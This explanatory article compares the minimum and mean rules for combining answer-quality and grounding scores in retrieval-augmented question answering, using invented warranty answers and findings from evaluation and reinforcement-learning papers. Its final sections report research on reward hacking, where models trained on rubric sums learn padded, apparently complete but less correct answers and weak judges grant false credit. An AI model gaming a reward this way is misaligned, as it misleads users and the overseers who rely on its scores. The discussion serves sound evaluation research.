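# Combining answer quality and grounding into one score: the minimum and the mean compared

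## The two scores and the four answers used as examples

Many question-answering systems built on language models work from a supplied text, such as a warranty, a clinical guideline or a company's help pages. Often the system first searches a collection for relevant passages and then writes its answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers who check such answers usually want to know whether the answer gives the user what they asked for and whether the source supports its claims. They score each separately, but because they generally have to choose between systems or answers, they tend to combine the two scores into one number.

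The simplest ways to combine the two scores are to take the lower one (the minimum rule) or their average, equal or weighted (the mean rule). Under the mean rule, a high score on one criterion compensates for a low score on the other. The minimum rule prevents this because it is a conjunctive rule, which gives full credit only when every criterion is met. The choice between them depends largely on how each treats two kinds of flawed answer. A confident unfaithful answer is fluent and looks complete, but makes claims that the source does not support. An incomplete faithful answer makes only supported claims, but omits part of what the user asked for.

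### What each score measures

Answer quality, written q, measures how well an answer serves the user's request, judged by its relevance, completeness and clarity. Grounding, written g, measures how far the given source supports the answer's claims. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Many papers use "faithfulness" instead of "grounding", and the two words mean the same thing here.

The grounding score g measures whether the source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. It falls when a model adds a correct fact from its training that the source does not contain, but not when the model repeats an error from the source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark for answers about long documents, applies this strictly by requiring a model to keep outside knowledge out of its answer even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

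The scores can come from people or from a judge, a language model that scores answers against stated criteria. For example, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) sets out simple, separate scales from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness and grounding in a passage. A 3 for completeness means that key aspects of the question are missing, and a 3 for grounding means that the answer mixes the passage with outside knowledge.

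Some quality scores take a more roundabout route. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, an early and still common toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, have a language model read the answer and write several questions that it would fit. They then turn these questions and the user's real one into vectors and average the similarities:

relevance = (1/n) × Σ sim(invented question i, real question)

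If an answer goes off topic or covers only part of the question, the questions generated from it should be unlike the real one. The score deliberately does not measure factual correctness.

Judges agree with people to a useful but limited degree. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health question answering, had two reviewers annotate 100 responses. On completeness, the reviewers' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was about 0.76, and the judge's agreement with each of them was 0.57 to 0.59. On faithfulness, the reviewers' agreement was about 0.60 and the judge's agreement with them was 0.6 to 0.7, so the judge agreed with the reviewers at least as well as they agreed with each other. By contrast, *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) audited 50 answers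 and found the judge weaker on faithfulness than on completeness.

Averages can also hide disagreement over individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of an assistant for student policies, people's groundedness scores averaged 1.632 out of 2 and the judge's averaged 1.667, but the kappa was only 0.40.

### From verdicts on statements to a grounding score

An answer usually makes several claims, and the source may support only some of them. A grounding judge therefore tends to check each claim separately and then combine the verdicts.

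Es and colleagues do this in two steps. A language model splits the answer into short statements, and then decides for each one whether the source supports it. The score is the share that pass:

g = supported statements / all statements

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this score. Its prompts ask for one-sentence answers, partly because fewer claims make the score less noisy. Having fewer claims also makes the score coarser. Rivera points out in *Evidence and relevance checks for Rasa agent replies*, a tutorial from a maker of customer-service software, that an answer with two statements can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. To reach a pass mark of 0.8, both statements must hold.

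Grounding can instead be scored as all-or-nothing. In one of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no attribution (a greeting, for example). Their benchmark then fails the whole answer if any informative claim lacks support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor benchmark, keeps that rule.

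The gap between the two methods can be large. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-sentence summary with one error, for which the share is 0.67 and the strict score is 0. People asked for one overall verdict often lean towards the share. The gap widens with length. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The expected share is 0.95 at any length, but the chance that all n claims are supported is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten claims and 36% for twenty. All-or-nothing scoring therefore penalises long answers even when their error rate is no higher. The share can instead be too lenient, since an answer with nine trivial truths and one wrong dose of a medicine scores 0.9.

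The two ways of computing g from the verdicts on statements are already a minimum and a mean, but they apply before g is combined with q. A developer can average the verdicts and then take the minimum of q and g, or take the minimum of the verdicts and then average q and g. Two evaluation systems that are both described as "strict" may therefore be strict at different levels.

### Four answers about a warranty

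In this invented example, the document is a dishwasher warranty, and a user asks which faults it covers, for how long, and how to claim. The warranty covers three faults (the pump, the door seal and the control panel) for 24 months. To claim, the owner sends the receipt to the retailer and quotes the serial number. That makes six facts in all.

The examples are four answers with illustrative scores. Each answer has a quality score, q, and a grounding score, g. A judge that receives only the question and the answer assigns q, and g is the share of the answer's statements that are supported.

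| Answer | What it contains | Supported statements | q | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three parts, fluently. The faults are right; the five-year term and the six claim steps are invented. | 3 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | The three covered faults, correctly, and nothing else. | 3 of 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C | Two of the faults and the right term, then two invented remarks about claiming. | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
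| D | Only that the document describes a warranty. | 1 of 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A is the confident unfaithful answer, and B is the incomplete faithful one. C is a mediocre answer of the kind real systems often produce, and D is the limiting case of an answer that is faithful but useless. If grounding were all-or-nothing, the grounding scores of A and C would drop to 0, while those of B and D would stay at 1.00. With the scores in the table, A has a slightly higher mean than C (0.625 against 0.60) but a much lower minimum (0.30 against 0.60).

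### Why neither score can replace the other

The judge's score of 0.95 for A's quality was reasonable given the information the judge had. The answer covers all three parts of the question clearly and in order, and nothing in its wording shows that the term is wrong.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a real case of this. A user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not answer the question. A judge given only this answer checked it three times and reported no error. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. The case is useful because the unfaithful answer was a cautious refusal, and an answer's tone, whether cautious or confident, is a poor guide to its grounding.

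Kumar and colleagues found the same effect on a public collection of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone (0.5 is chance). Three judges, which differed in price by a factor of 10 or more, scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. A more capable judge may recognise some false claims without the source, but it cannot check a claim about the terms of a particular dishwasher warranty.

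Evaluators sometimes ask a judge for a faithfulness score without giving it the source. Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, compared six ways of retrieving scientific papers. Their judge received the question and the answer but none of the papers. It rated faithfulness at 3.99 to 4.71 out of 5, well above its ratings for completeness. It also accepted as genuine 30 answers that one system had written without any retrieved evidence. Such a rating measures how well supported an answer sounds, and Rathi and colleagues list it among their limitations.

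Giving the quality judge the source as well might help with some faults, but it can make it harder to judge whether the response answers the request. Jacovi and colleagues tested three judges on whether a response sufficiently addresses the request, with and without the document. All three did better without it on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts (Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 56.28 without the document and 47.56 with it). Those models are from 2024, and the result may not carry over to current ones. Withholding the source from the quality judge is common, though. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing company question-answering systems, the judge gets the retrieved documents when it scores faithfulness but not when it scores completeness or relevance. For those it gets a reference answer, and a judge with a correct answer could notice A's five-year term.

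D fails in the opposite way. A grounding judge would not mark it down, because the document supports its one statement. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy as described in a report. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean and "has some challenges too". The report supports all of this, but the user learns almost nothing. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a reply containing only greetings would pass, because it makes no claim that could fail.

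Both versions of the benchmark therefore add a gate, a rule that gives no credit or only capped credit unless a response passes a threshold on one chosen criterion. Here, a response that does not sufficiently address the request counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. In the first version, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models. The effect was modest, but nobody had trained those models to score well on this benchmark's grounding measure.

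### Where completeness belongs

B's score depends on whether completeness counts toward quality or grounding. Here it counts toward q, so B loses marks for quality and keeps full marks for grounding. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, count it toward grounding. In their example, a personnel department asks a model about a candidate's résumé. One response omits an important qualification, and another adds one that the résumé does not mention. Lee and colleagues treat both as failures of grounding because both misrepresent the candidate.

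Their score combines two shares. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the source contains, which is g as defined above. Recall is the share of the needed facts that the answer contains. The combination is F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Although neither answer has changed, B's grounding falls from 1.00 to 0.67 because its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/6. D's grounding falls to 0 because its recall is 0.

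Other schemes score answer quality and grounding separately. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) treats faithfulness as precision against the source and correctness as recall against a known right answer. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues ask separately whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything. Measuring coverage alone would have missed a large difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their coverage rates were similar, at 57.8% and 59.9% of responses, but Grok 4 avoided contradiction in only 32.0% of its responses, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.

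A developer who takes a quality score from one scheme and a grounding score from another can easily count completeness twice. An omission then lowers both scores, so good grounding no longer fully makes up for it in the mean, as it should.

### What people use the combined number for

One use of the combined score is to compare systems, as a leaderboard does. Any single answer's score matters little for this purpose, because systems are compared by their averages over hundreds or thousands of questions.

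A score can also be used to choose among several answers to the same question, in which case only their order matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) measures how often different ways of combining verdicts put the right answer first. With the small model Mistral-7B on one dataset, the rate ranged from 68% to 90% depending on the method. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it ranged only from 95% to 97%, so the choice of method may matter most when the verdicts are unreliable.

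The third use is training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise a number called the reward. Where no exact check of an answer exists, the reward often comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge checks the answer against. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026), the judge marks one criterion at a time as present or absent, and the marks go into a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the decision of which criteria to check in any such reward from the decision of how to turn the verdicts into one number. Most research has gone into choosing the criteria.

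Both papers train with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt (eight, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) and rewards each one relative to the group. In its usual form it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and if all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This would happen if the reward were g alone and a group held only answers like B and D, so training on that group would not make the model more likely to name the covered faults. The effect of a combining rule over repeated updates therefore depends on the differences in reward it leaves between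 answers to the same question.

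## What the minimum and the mean each reward

For an answer with quality q and grounding g, the two rules are:

mean = (q + g) / 2

minimum = min(q, g)

The two are more closely related than they look. Two numbers lie at equal distances on either side of their midpoint, and that distance is half the gap between them. The lower number is therefore the midpoint minus half the gap:

min(q, g) = (q + g)/2 − |q − g|/2

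The minimum is the mean minus a penalty for imbalance between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the penalty is zero and the two rules give the same result. They differ most for an answer that scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, which has a mean of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.

### How the rules rank the warranty answers

| Answer | q | g | Mean | Half the gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
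| A (confident, unfaithful) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| B (faithful, incomplete) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C (mediocre on both) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D (faithful, useless) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The mean ranks the answers B, A, C, D, and the minimum ranks them C, B, A, D.

The mean puts A above C because A's fluency and apparent completeness compensate for its invented five-year term and claim steps. The margin is only 0.025, so a slightly harsher judge would reverse the order, but the rule itself doesn't prevent an answer like A from ranking higher.

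The same thing happens with longer lists of criteria. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) describes a system for scoring agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. In one example, an agent scores 5 out of 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average is 3.8, which clears a pass mark of 3.5. Ding argues that no single pass mark on the average can prevent this, but that is true only if the scores have no upper limit. Reasoning has a weight of 30% in the example, so a pass mark of 4.4 would guarantee at least a 3 for reasoning. But it would also reject an agent that scored 4 on everything, so Ding's point still holds in practice. Ding's remedy is a separate floor for each criterion. If q and g have the same floor, this is equivalent to a pass mark on the minimum, because the minimum reaches a given level exactly when both scores do.

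The minimum also gives awkward results. It scores D at 0.10 and A at 0.30, even though D is useless but not misleading, while an owner who believes A may try to claim in the fourth year. The mean also puts D below A, but by a smaller margin. Neither rule measures harm, and a developer who prefers a useless answer to a misleading one will not get that ordering from either rule here.

The minimum ranks C, with its two invented remarks, above B, which is correct throughout, because B's perfect grounding does nothing to offset what it leaves out. The mean puts B ahead by 0.10. The minimum therefore favours balance between the two criteria rather than faithfulness alone, and this includes answers that are equally mediocre on both.

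These orderings depend on g being the share of supported statements. If g is instead 1 when every statement is supported and 0 otherwise, the minimum gives B 0.40, D 0.10, and A and C 0, so both of its awkward results disappear. The mean gives B 0.70, D 0.55, A 0.475 and C 0.30, which also puts D above A but widens A's lead over C. In this example, the rule for computing g from the verdicts on statements matters about as much as the rule for combining g with q.

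The minimum also discards the higher score. An incoherent answer that was as badly grounded as A, with q = 0.30 and g = 0.30, would have the same minimum as A, but its mean would be 0.30 and A's would be 0.625. As long as grounding is the lower score, the minimum won't show a developer whether a system is getting better at writing clear answers.

### What one more point earns

When a combined score is used as a target, the incentives it creates depend on how much the score rises when q or g rises.

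Under the mean, each extra point of q or g adds half a point to the score. With unequal weights the two rates differ, but each is still fixed. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, calls this constant compensability, meaning that the same gain on another indicator offsets a given deficit whatever the country's current scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that if every criterion adds at a fixed rate however hard it is to satisfy, a model trained to maximise the total should favour the easiest criteria. In the paper's medical example, a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the score as a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care, and the reminder is far easier for the model to produce.

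For answers about a source text, the easiest points to gain are probably those for fluency and apparent completeness. Raising A's quality from 0.95 to 1.00 would raise its mean by 0.025 even if every added word were invented, provided that g did not fall.

Under the minimum, each point added to the lower score raises the combined score by one point until the lower score reaches the higher one, while points added to the higher score have no effect. A's combined score therefore rises only if its grounding improves, however polished its prose. C's two scores are equal, so its combined score rises only if both improve.

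A similar calculation applies when each criterion gets only a pass or a fail. The minimum is then 1 if every criterion passes and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the product. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calculates the incentive under the simplifying assumption that the criteria pass or fail independently. Raising one criterion's chance of passing then raises the expected minimum in proportion to the chance that all the others in its group pass. Suppose a model's answers pass on quality 95% of the time and on grounding 30% of the time. A small increase in the grounding rate raises the expected minimum by 0.95 times that increase, while the same increase in the quality rate raises it by 0.30 times. The model again has more incentive to improve the weaker criterion, but improving the stronger one still raises the expected minimum because answers differ in which criterion they fail.

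The paper also measured such incentives by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under a weighted sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. When the same criteria were grouped, and a group earned credit only if all its criteria were met, the same edit lowered the reward by 0.3 points. That is within noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved each reward by about one point. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under the grouping. So the grouping removed the reward for padding but still barely penalised the omission. One possible reason is that many groups had already failed, so missing another criterion could not lower their score. The criteria came from medical checklists and were not q and g, but the minimum has the same weakness.

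That weakness matters for answers that are faithful but incomplete. B's grounding is 1.00 and its quality is 0.40, so its grounding could fall to 0.40 without lowering the minimum. Suppose the model adds a sentence with an invented warranty term to B. Three of its four statements now have support, so g drops to 0.75. The answer looks more complete, and a quality judge that can't see the source might raise q to 0.60. In this case, the minimum rewards the invention by rising from 0.40 to 0.60, while the mean slightly discourages it by falling from 0.70 to 0.675.

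The mean is not the safer rule in general, since it too would have rewarded the invented sentence if that sentence had raised q by more than the 0.25 it took from g. Any loss of grounding lowers the mean by half that loss, but a large enough gain in quality can offset it. The minimum is unaffected by a loss of grounding while grounding is the higher score, and falls by the full amount once grounding is the lower one. It therefore gives strong protection against answers like A but none against the first few inventions in an answer like B.

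All these rates are per point of score, and a point can represent different amounts of real improvement on the two criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that equal weights do not yield equal contributions, because a criterion's influence also depends on the gap between the judge's scores for answers that satisfy it and answers that do not.

### Mirror-image answers and unequal weights

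The mean with equal weights and the minimum also both stay the same when q and g swap values. For example, an answer with q = 0.9 and g = 0.3 is confident but unfaithful, while one with q = 0.3 and g = 0.9 is incomplete but mostly faithful. Both have a mean of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.3.

Many developers would consider an invented warranty term worse than an incomplete answer, because a reader can often see that an answer is incomplete and ask again, but may have no way of noticing the invention. Switching from the mean to the minimum does not account for this difference, because the penalty for imbalance is the same whichever score is lower. To penalize poor grounding more heavily, the developer has to use unequal weights or a gate on grounding.

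Unequal weights are easy to add to the mean. If w is the weight on grounding, the score is (1 − w)q + wg. With w = 0.6, the faithful answer in the mirror-image pair gets 0.66 and the confident unfaithful one gets 0.54, as intended.

The effect on the four warranty answers is less satisfactory. A falls below C once w passes about 0.54, but D overtakes A at about 0.55 and C at about 0.56. At w = 0.6 the scores are 0.76 for B, 0.64 for D, 0.60 for C and 0.56 for A. Almost no weight puts A below C without also promoting D, which is no use to anyone. The exact thresholds come from the invented scores, but the problem is general, because more weight on grounding helps every faithful answer, however empty.

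People usually choose weights to show how important each criterion is. The OECD handbook points out that the weights in a weighted sum instead set how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.6 on grounding and 0.4 on quality, a gain of 1.5 points in quality makes up for a loss of one point in grounding. A weighted sum is therefore unsuitable, whatever the weights, for a developer who thinks no gain in quality can make up for a loss in grounding.

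### Why the order of averaging matters

To compare systems, a developer has to combine q and g and average over a test set. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several rewards, explains that a linear rule commutes with averaging and a nonlinear one does not. The order of the two steps therefore matters for the minimum, which is nonlinear, but not for the mean.

Suppose a system scores q = 1 and g = 0 on half its answers, and q = 0 and g = 1 on the other half. The minimum is 0 for every answer, so the average of the minimums is also 0. If the developer instead averages each criterion across all the answers and then takes the minimum, both averages are 0.5 and so is the final score. The system then looks middling on both criteria, even though every answer scored 1 on one and 0 on the other.

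Averaging each criterion over all the answers and then taking the minimum never gives a lower result than taking each answer's minimum and then averaging. An answer's minimum is no higher than its q or its g, so the average of the minimums is no higher than the average of either. By the identity, taking the minimum first subtracts half the average size of the gap between q and g. Averaging first subtracts half the gap between their averages, which is smaller when gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The two results are equal only if one criterion is lower than or tied with the other on every answer.

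The order of averaging and taking the minimum can also change which system wins. Suppose half of one system's answers are like A and half are like B, while all of another's are like C. The mixed system averages 0.675 on quality and 0.65 on grounding, so taking the minimum of the averages puts it ahead, 0.65 to 0.60. If we take the minimum for each answer and then average, it loses, 0.35 to 0.60. A test set that mixes easy and hard questions could easily produce this pattern if a system answers some questions cautiously and makes unsupported claims on others.

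The same confusion has long affected the scoring of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two different formulas that were both called "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other computes F1 from the average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst proved that the second score is never lower than the first and can be as much as 0.5 higher. The gap is largest when half the classes have precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the rest have the reverse. In one of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raised the second score from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the first from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend using the first formula and, at the very least, stating which one was used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) still found the second formula in many papers.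 The proofs concern F1, but by the argument above, the minimum behaves in the same way.

Whether to average or combine the scores first depends on how many results the user relies on. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several rewards at once, call the result of averaging first the "scalarised expected return" and the result of combining first the "expected scalarised return". According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), averaging first suits a user who benefits from many runs of the system, and combining first suits one who depends on a single run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one strategy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined return of zero in every run. An owner with a broken dishwasher usually reads one answer, and if it invents the warranty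 term, a faithful answer to somebody else does not help. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) similarly notes that combining first captures how good each individual outcome is.

That paper also describes a third option, applying the rule at every step within a run. Here, that would mean combining q and g sentence by sentence. But completeness is a property of the whole answer, so the single answer seems the natural unit.

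Published methods do not always take the minimum for each answer. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes a way of training language models on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its worst-case version aims for a model with no obvious drawback on any objective, but it sets a threshold for each objective's expected reward, so it averages over answers first. With q and g as the objectives and a threshold of 0.65, the system that alternates between A and B would pass, although none of its answers has a minimum above 0.40.

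### The power mean

The minimum and the mean both belong to a larger family, the power means. For positive scores and equal weights, the formula is:

M(p) = ((qᵖ + gᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far a high score can compensate for a low one. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, √(q × g), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which F1 uses. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. The result never rises as p falls, so every rule with p below 1 gives a score between the minimum and the mean.

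A small increase in a score x raises the combined score M by ½ × (M/x)^(1 − p) times that increase. The table shows this rate for an answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, in either order.

| p | Rule | Combined score | Pay per point on the lower score | Pay per point on the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| → 0 | Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
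| → −∞ | Minimum | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

The geometric and harmonic means mostly reward improving the lower score, but they still give some reward for improving the higher one. The OECD handbook similarly notes that under a geometric mean, a country gains more from improving a sector where it scores badly than one where it already does well, so countries with low scores tend to prefer the ordinary mean. The handbook adds that the geometric mean is also unsuitable if no amount of success on one goal should make up for failure on another.

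If an answer scores zero on one criterion, its combined score is zero for any p of 0 or below, but not for p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, for example, an answer with q = 1 and g = 0 still gets 0.25. A developer who wants a wholly unsupported answer to score zero therefore needs a p of 0 or below, but does not need to use the minimum.

Xiong and Singh consider values of p up to 1. They note that principles from social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences, lead to this family. They say that nearly all earlier training methods used only p = 1, which can favour one objective at the expense of another.

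The formula can also take unequal weights, but they matter less as p falls and have no effect in the limit, which is the minimum. If grounding has a weight of 0.9 and quality 0.1, the minimum is still the lower score. A developer who considers unfaithfulness worse than omission can therefore use weights to reflect that in the mean, the geometric mean or the harmonic mean, but not in the minimum.

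## Whether averaging trains models to give confident unfaithful answers

An average that puts answer A above answer C makes only one small ranking mistake on a leaderboard, but in training the same mistake leads the model to write more answers of the kind that scored well. A model trained on the average of q and g may therefore learn to write like A.

The argument is that a weighted sum trades one criterion for another at a fixed rate, so it favours whichever criteria are easiest to satisfy. A language model already writes fluently before this training begins, and adding another item to a list takes only a few words. Keeping every claim within a source is harder. Quality should therefore improve first, and grounding should suffer wherever the two conflict.

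GRPO can magnify small differences in reward because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose a model samples the warranty answers A, C and D, and does not yet write answers like B. Under the mean, their rewards are 0.625, 0.60 and 0.55. A leads C by only 0.025, but the advantages are about +1.07 for A, +0.27 for C and −1.34 for D, so the update favours A most. Under the minimum, the advantages are −0.16, +1.30 and −1.14, and the update favours C. The effect under the mean is weaker if the model already writes some answers that are better than A. With B added to the group, A's advantage drops to +0.12, and B's is +1.50.

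The argument so far concerns which behaviour the reward favours. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says that its own version of the argument does not prove that training will find that behaviour. The paper also has the most detailed experiment on whether it does.

### The same medical criteria under different rules

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on medical questions, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria. In the standard version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. Other versions used the same criteria but combined the verdicts differently. The researchers trained each main version three times with different random seeds.

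A judge from another model family then scored the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each particular question, which resemble the training rubrics and supply the number that papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that played no part in training. One of them asks whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. These are the results for the 4B model, out of 100:

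| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped; a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the paper's own method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

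Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1, so a developer who tracked only coverage would have missed the decline. The 8B model followed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat run that saved the 4B model every 50 steps, most of the decline came early. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8 at step 300.

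In one example, the model trained on the sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

Two judges who compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum. One preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

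Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, but also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. These changes brought appropriateness to 36.8, and to 45.8 on the 8B model.

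The researchers also tested several other explanations for the collapse. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Shifting the weighted sum toward the more important criteria did not help either. Appropriateness was 25.3 after they tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and gave needless tests a negative weight.

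A strong penalty for drifting away from the untrained model's outputs restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. Coverage was only 28.4, and the answers were nearly as short as before. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Lower appropriateness therefore came from repeatedly training the model to increase the sum, rather than from using a rubric score to select good answers here.

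The experiment is weaker support for the minimum than it may seem, because the single overall score did as well as ProRubric without being a conjunctive rule. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did as well, at 36.3, so the researchers do not claim that hard conjunction is better. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

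The version closest to a strict minimum put every criterion into one all-or-nothing group. It scored 36.9 on appropriateness but only 33.5 on coverage. In 63% to 66% of the groups of eight answers that GRPO sampled, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

No change to the combining rule brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1 either. ProRubric still sums its group scores, and the model trained with it wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's. The untrained model's score also somewhat overstates the quality of its answers, because part of it comes from cautious answers that miss most of the question-specific criteria.

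More importantly, these criteria were not q and g. The models had no source text, and no criterion measured whether a source supported a claim. Coverage resembles the completeness part of q, but appropriateness is much broader than grounding. The paper's separate tests in other subjects suggest that the model's main fault was padding. In science, the share of answers that avoided needless or repeated material fell by 35 to 36 points, while the share that dealt first with the main request rose by 1 point. The experiment thus shows that training on a sum led a model to write longer and apparently more complete answers, but it does not show that the additions were false.

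### What the untrained model's answers reveal

Researchers can use the paper's edit test to look for this incentive before training a model. Under the sum, naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the key advice lowered it, so an answer could lose its most important recommendation, gain a medical term and still score higher.

Other edits narrow down what the judge rewarded. Naming only the general topic changed the reward by −0.4, which is within noise, so the gain came from naming specific items. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test went unpenalized (+0.3) because no criterion forbade such tests. Grouping the criteria made little difference to the effect of that edit (−1.4), but with ProRubric's failure clauses, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8.

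The researchers repeated part of the test in other subjects and compared the results with those from training on the sum. They scored appropriateness in this comparison on four general criteria, so the medical figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
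| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

The test identifies medicine, where bare naming earned the most reward and the collapse was worst, but it works much less well elsewhere. Naming earned nothing in science, yet appropriateness still fell, probably because the reward favoured correct but unrequested material. The same was true of writing, but appropriateness improved there, and the researchers do not explain why. Developers can use the edits to spot an easy way to earn reward, but not to predict reliably how much harm it will do.

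### Whether the rule or the rubric is at fault

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal and explained it differently. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. They trace it to judges giving credit wrongly and to rubrics omitting important ways an answer can fail.

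Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weighted sum of criteria, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then checked the verdicts. Each time the training judge found that an answer newly satisfied a criterion, the researchers recorded whether all three models rejected that verdict. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

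A better judge removed most of the false credit, but the reversal remained. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that require only that something be present, while factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality declined. This is closer to the confident unfaithful answer than anything in the ProRubric experiment, because completeness rose while correctness fell. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, from correlational evidence only, that rewarding a model for mentioning things leads to longer answers with more claims, and so more chances of being wrong.

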